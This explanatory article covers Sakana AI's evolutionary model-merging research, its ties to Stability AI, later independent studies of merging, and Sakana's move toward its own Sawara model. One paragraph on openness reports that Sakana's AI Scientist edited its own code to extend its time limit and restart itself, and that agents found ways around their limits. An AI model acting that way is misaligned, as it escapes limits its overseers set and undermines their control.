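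Suppose two people fine-tune the same model, and one of its weights goes from 0.5 to 0.7 in the first version and to 0.9 in the second. Merging the versions equally gives 0.8, the average. Counting the first version three times as heavily gives 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.75. The merge repeats this calculation for every other weight, with no further training. This can work because both versions started from the same model, so each weight still has much the same function in both.

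Averaging can also wipe out what the two versions learned. If another weight starts at −0.3 and moves to −0.1 in one version and −0.7 in the other, the average is −0.4, close to where it began. To avoid this, a method called TIES-Merging ignores very small changes, checks whether the increases or decreases are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction. Here the decrease is larger, so the merged weight would be −0.7. Another method, DARE, deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

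Stable Diffusion made model merging popular. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), Sakana's paper on the subject, describes how the model's release led to many specialised versions, such as ones for photorealism or anime, which people could blend using free software. For some time, these blends were the most popular versions. But this all happened in public, and Ha could have followed it just as well from Google. Researchers had also been averaging the weights of other kinds of models. Ha's example shows that Stability's product influenced him, but it is much weaker evidence that his job there did. He did not mention the company in the interview.

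### Sakana's search for a recipe

People who merged models mostly relied on intuition to choose which models to combine and in what proportions. Akiba and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the proportions. They wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, and started with one Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, and two English maths models, WizardMath and Abel. All three are based on Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI.

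The researchers first searched for the best way to mix the models' weights. Each source model had two settings, how heavily to count its changes and what share of them to keep, so the algorithm had only six numbers to choose. It built merged models from nine combinations at a time, scored them on maths questions and chose the next nine from near the best. After 1,000 trials, the researchers kept the combination with the highest score. They had also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, but this brought no notable improvement because there were so few questions to learn from.

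The other search kept the weights unchanged and looked for a path through the layers. A language model processes text in a fixed sequence of layers, 32 in each of these models. A merged model can run through some layers of one model, cross to the other and come back. With 64 layers to choose from and up to 60 steps, there are about 10^109 possible paths. The researchers cut this to about 10^58 by repeating the full sequence of layers three times and letting the algorithm include or skip each one. The algorithm also learned to scale the signal at each crossing, because each layer was trained on input from its usual neighbour. When the researchers removed the scaling from their best model, its performance fell by more than 20 percent.

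Sakana AI tested the resulting models on 250 school maths problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. For the search, the team translated 1,069 other problems from the same collection. They avoided the collection's training problems because the maths models had already been trained on them. They also measured general Japanese ability by averaging scores on nine tests.

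| Model | Parameters | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (source) | 7 billion | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (source) | 7 billion | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (source) | 7 billion | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE and TIES, without a search | 7 billion | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Evolved mix of weights | 7 billion | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved path through layers | 10 billion | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches combined | 10 billion | 55.2 | 66.2 |
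| Stability's Japanese StableLM | 70 billion | 17.2 | 68.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 50.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | not public | 78.8 | not tested |

The search over weights clearly helped, adding almost 17 points to what the same merging method scored with standard settings. Fine-tuning a single source model on the same 1,069 problems scored 43.2 at best and usually made its general Japanese worse. The second search is less impressive, since combining it with the first added 3.2 points, or eight problems out of 250, and lowered the general Japanese score.

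The jump from 30 to 52 also overstates how much mathematics the merged model gained. WizardMath gets 83.2 percent on the English version of such problems, so it already had the mathematical ability but lacked the Japanese. When Akiba and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models, they found cases where the maths model had reasoned correctly in English and merging only switched its answer to Japanese. This is still useful to a Japanese speaker, but it combines two existing skills.

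### The ingredients from Stability

The Japanese source model was built on a Stability model, though Stability released none of the three source models itself. AUGMXNT's *shisa-gamma-7b-v1* describes it as a fine-tuned version of Japanese Stable LM Base Gamma 7B. Stability had made that model by continuing the pre-training of Mistral 7B on about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, mostly to teach it Japanese. Stability AI's *Japanese Stable LM Base Gamma 7B* credits this pre-training to Takuya Akiba and lists Makoto Shing among those who worked on other parts of the model. Both men soon moved to Sakana, and the merging paper lists them as its first two authors.

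Sakana's image model, EvoSDXL-JP, has an even closer connection to Stability. Sakana AI's *EvoSDXL-JP-v1* lists five source models, including two that Stability had published, SDXL and a Japanese version of it. *Japanese Stable Diffusion XL* credits the Japanese version to Shing, Akiba and Chi. The other three were SDXL variants from other developers. Sakana also used Stability's adaptation of a public program for the general Japanese tests. It compared its model that answers questions about pictures with one that Shing and Akiba had made at Stability. On questions about Japanese culture, the Stability model scored 40.5 and Sakana's best model scored 51.2.

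Ha was not the source of these links. Stability released its Japanese language model in October 2023, four months after he resigned, and Akiba started the merging project. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Ha gave overall guidance, technical advice and help with the writing. Sakana did not need inside access to the language model, because Stability had released it under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and alter it. But Akiba and Shing knew from their own work what the model could do, which probably made it easier to see its value for merging.

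Both search tools existed before Ha or Akiba worked at Stability AI. The search over layers used EvoJAX, a toolkit that Ha and Yujin Tang had released while at Google. The search over weights used Optuna, which Akiba and others had published in 2019.

### How well merging has held up

The paper appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, and two widely used software packages adopted the method. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls it landmark work. The survey also describes Bayesian optimisation as an alternative. This method uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next, and it finds similarly good mixtures with far fewer trials. A search takes more computation than a single merge, and Sakana's 1,000 trials on 1,069 problems required over a million answers.

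Sakana continued the work in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), in which its researchers made models compete to keep the population varied. Starting from untrained models, this method reached higher accuracy than the other merging methods they tried. A standard evolutionary algorithm that combined pairs of models improved quickly at first but settled on a worse solution because its models had become too alike.

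Independent tests of merging have been less encouraging. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six methods of merging up to twelve publicly available versions of each of four models. Only the oldest and simplest method, which adds up all the changes, reliably improved performance, generally by less than 1 percent on average. TIES-Merging hardly changed the original model's performance.

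In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained their own specialist models in mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using software tools, and then tried to combine them. With their larger models, the best merge kept 99 percent of the specialists' performance on average but only 56 percent in tool use, the skill that AI agents most need. Training a new model under the specialists' supervision kept nearly all of the tool-use performance but cost more.

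Neither study used an evolutionary search, and Sakana's results suggest that well-chosen settings make a large difference. TIES-Merging with standard settings scored only 4.4 on the Japanese maths problems. But Sakana's search targeted one narrow skill for which test questions were readily available. Sakana has not shown that a search would make merging work for tool use, and merging looks more like a way to combine particular skills with little compute than a replacement for training.

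### Working with less computing

Ha told Lux Capital that he encourages new ideas by limiting resources. If Sakana had spent its whole $30 million on day one on a three-year Google Cloud contract, he said, every idle minute would have felt like waste. The researchers would have looked for a model large enough to use all the machines, which he considered more of an engineering problem. Instead, he bought a few workstations with two graphics processors each and told the researchers they had these to experiment with.

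Ha may have had Stability in mind, since computing was its largest cost and he could have seen up close how hard it was to pay for a large cluster. But he didn't draw that comparison himself, and his example was a Google contract. He had also built tiny neural networks at Google before he joined Stability, and before that he had worked on a single laptop because he had nothing else.

Ha gave an older example in an October 2026 talk, which is included in Sakana AI's report on its symposium. About ten years earlier, he had asked an AI to both design and control a two-legged robot. When he penalised size and energy use, it produced a small robot that walked like an insect. When he removed every limit, it produced a giant with no brain that fell over towards the goal. Ha concluded that intelligence arises from constraints, as it did in evolution. The story illustrates this well but proves little,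 since it also shows that a badly chosen goal gives silly results.

Sakana had practical reasons to be frugal too. AWS's *Letting nature lead*, a promotional article from Amazon's cloud business, mentions a global shortage of graphics processors as background to the founders' approach. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 announcement of a laboratory for self-improving AI, says that Japan has modest computing power compared with the largest American companies and calls efficiency "a structural necessity". Ha's principle and Sakana's circumstances both favored frugality, so it is hard to tell how much of it was a choice.

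Merging was also cheap for Sakana partly because others had already paid to train the models. Akiba and colleagues estimated that the Japanese pre-training behind Shisa Gamma could have taken more than 10,000 hours of processor time. Stability paid for that training, and Mistral AI had paid for the original model. A company that relies on merging needs others to keep training models and releasing them for free.

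### Did Sakana stay open?

Sakana AI began with open releases. Its *Evolutionary Model Merge* introduced three models in March 2024. The company immediately released two of them openly, a language model and a model that answers questions about images. It released the third, an image model, later and only for research and education.

A merged model inherits the licence restrictions of its component models. WizardMath came with a Microsoft licence that allowed only non-commercial research, so Sakana had to release its main language model on the same terms. Akiba and colleagues thought this fell short of real open source. They replaced WizardMath with a freely licensed maths model, ran the search again and got almost the same result, 52.4 on the maths problems. Sakana AI released this second version as *EvoLLM-JP-A-v1-7B* under an Apache licence.

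In August 2024 Sakana also published the code of the AI Scientist, a system that designs machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. Sakana warned that in tests the system had edited its own code to give itself more time and, in one case, to start itself repeatedly. It advised users to run the system in a sealed-off environment without free access to the internet but, as with Stable Diffusion's licence, could not make them comply. In *The Next Paradigm* the company says the failures it has seen include agents that find ways around their limits, and it promises to publish its research openly, "including negative results".

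Customers use Sakana's main products, Namazu and Fugu, through its services, much as they would a closed model. Sakana still relies on open weights for Namazu, a series introduced in March 2026, which it makes by adapting the largest open models from other developers to Japanese needs. Fugu has a "conductor" model that assigns work to a pool of other models and combines their output.

Sakana AI traces its work on combining models back to merging. It describes its 2024 research as "mixing to create" a model and its 2025 research as "mixing to use" several. Merging works only with open models because it requires the weights of every model being merged. A conductor needs only the models' answers, so it can also use closed ones. Ha describes Fugu as a way of drawing on the world's leading models alongside Sakana's own.

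Sakana has remained fairly open with its research but much less open with its products. This resembles Mostaque's plan to give away general models and charge for adapted ones, which Ha would have known well, but it is not good evidence of influence because many AI companies publish research to attract staff and keep their products proprietary.

### Why Sakana decided to train its own model

At the symposium in Tokyo on 26 October 2026, Ha said, as he often had before, that foundation models, the large general models that others adapt to many tasks, lose value faster than almost any other financial asset in history. He admitted that this was awkward for someone who had founded a company to make AI models. At the same event, Sakana announced that it would pre-train its own series of models, provisionally called Sawara.

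Sakana had long argued against training models from scratch too readily. The merging paper suggested that governments and large institutions could try an evolved prototype before paying for a model from scratch, "if that is even needed at all". In the 2023 CNBC interview, Ha said he did not want to run just another language-model company. That did not rule out training a model, but it meant Sakana's would have to be different.

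The reason he gave in 2026 was Japan's independence in AI, which he thinks requires a country to be able to build the technology from scratch, adapt models to its own values, and combine the best models available. Sakana already had Namazu for adapting models and Fugu for combining them, but nothing for building them from scratch. He also wants language models designed from the start to act as agents. They would work with world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment, and the AI Scientist would help improve both. He still maintained that adding more data and computing was not the only way forward.

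Control is another reason. According to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026), training from scratch would let Sakana choose the data and methods, and Ha intends the smaller model for organisations that want to run it on their own computers. These could include the defence and intelligence bodies that Sakana works for. The company can also better afford to train from scratch now that it has raised $200 million in its Series B round.

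A model can still lose its value. Sakana plans to begin pre-training Sawara Small in December 2026 and publish the weights in spring 2027, and other developers may have released something better by then. Starting small limits the possible loss, and the skill of training a model lasts longer than the model. That would reconcile Ha's remark with his decision, but it is an inference from his emphasis on being able to build the technology. Sawara Large is to follow, and Ha will find it harder to stay frugal with that model.

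Sawara also resembles an idea of Mostaque's. In February 2023, when Ha worked for him, Mostaque said somebody had to build a "Japan model". Ha may have taken the idea from Stability, but by 2026 the wish for national AI was common enough that he need not have. The firmer connection is Akiba, now Sakana's chief scientist, who carried out the Japanese pre-training of Stability's model and presented Sawara at the symposium three years later. At Stability he started from Mistral's weights, but Sawara will have to be trained from scratch.
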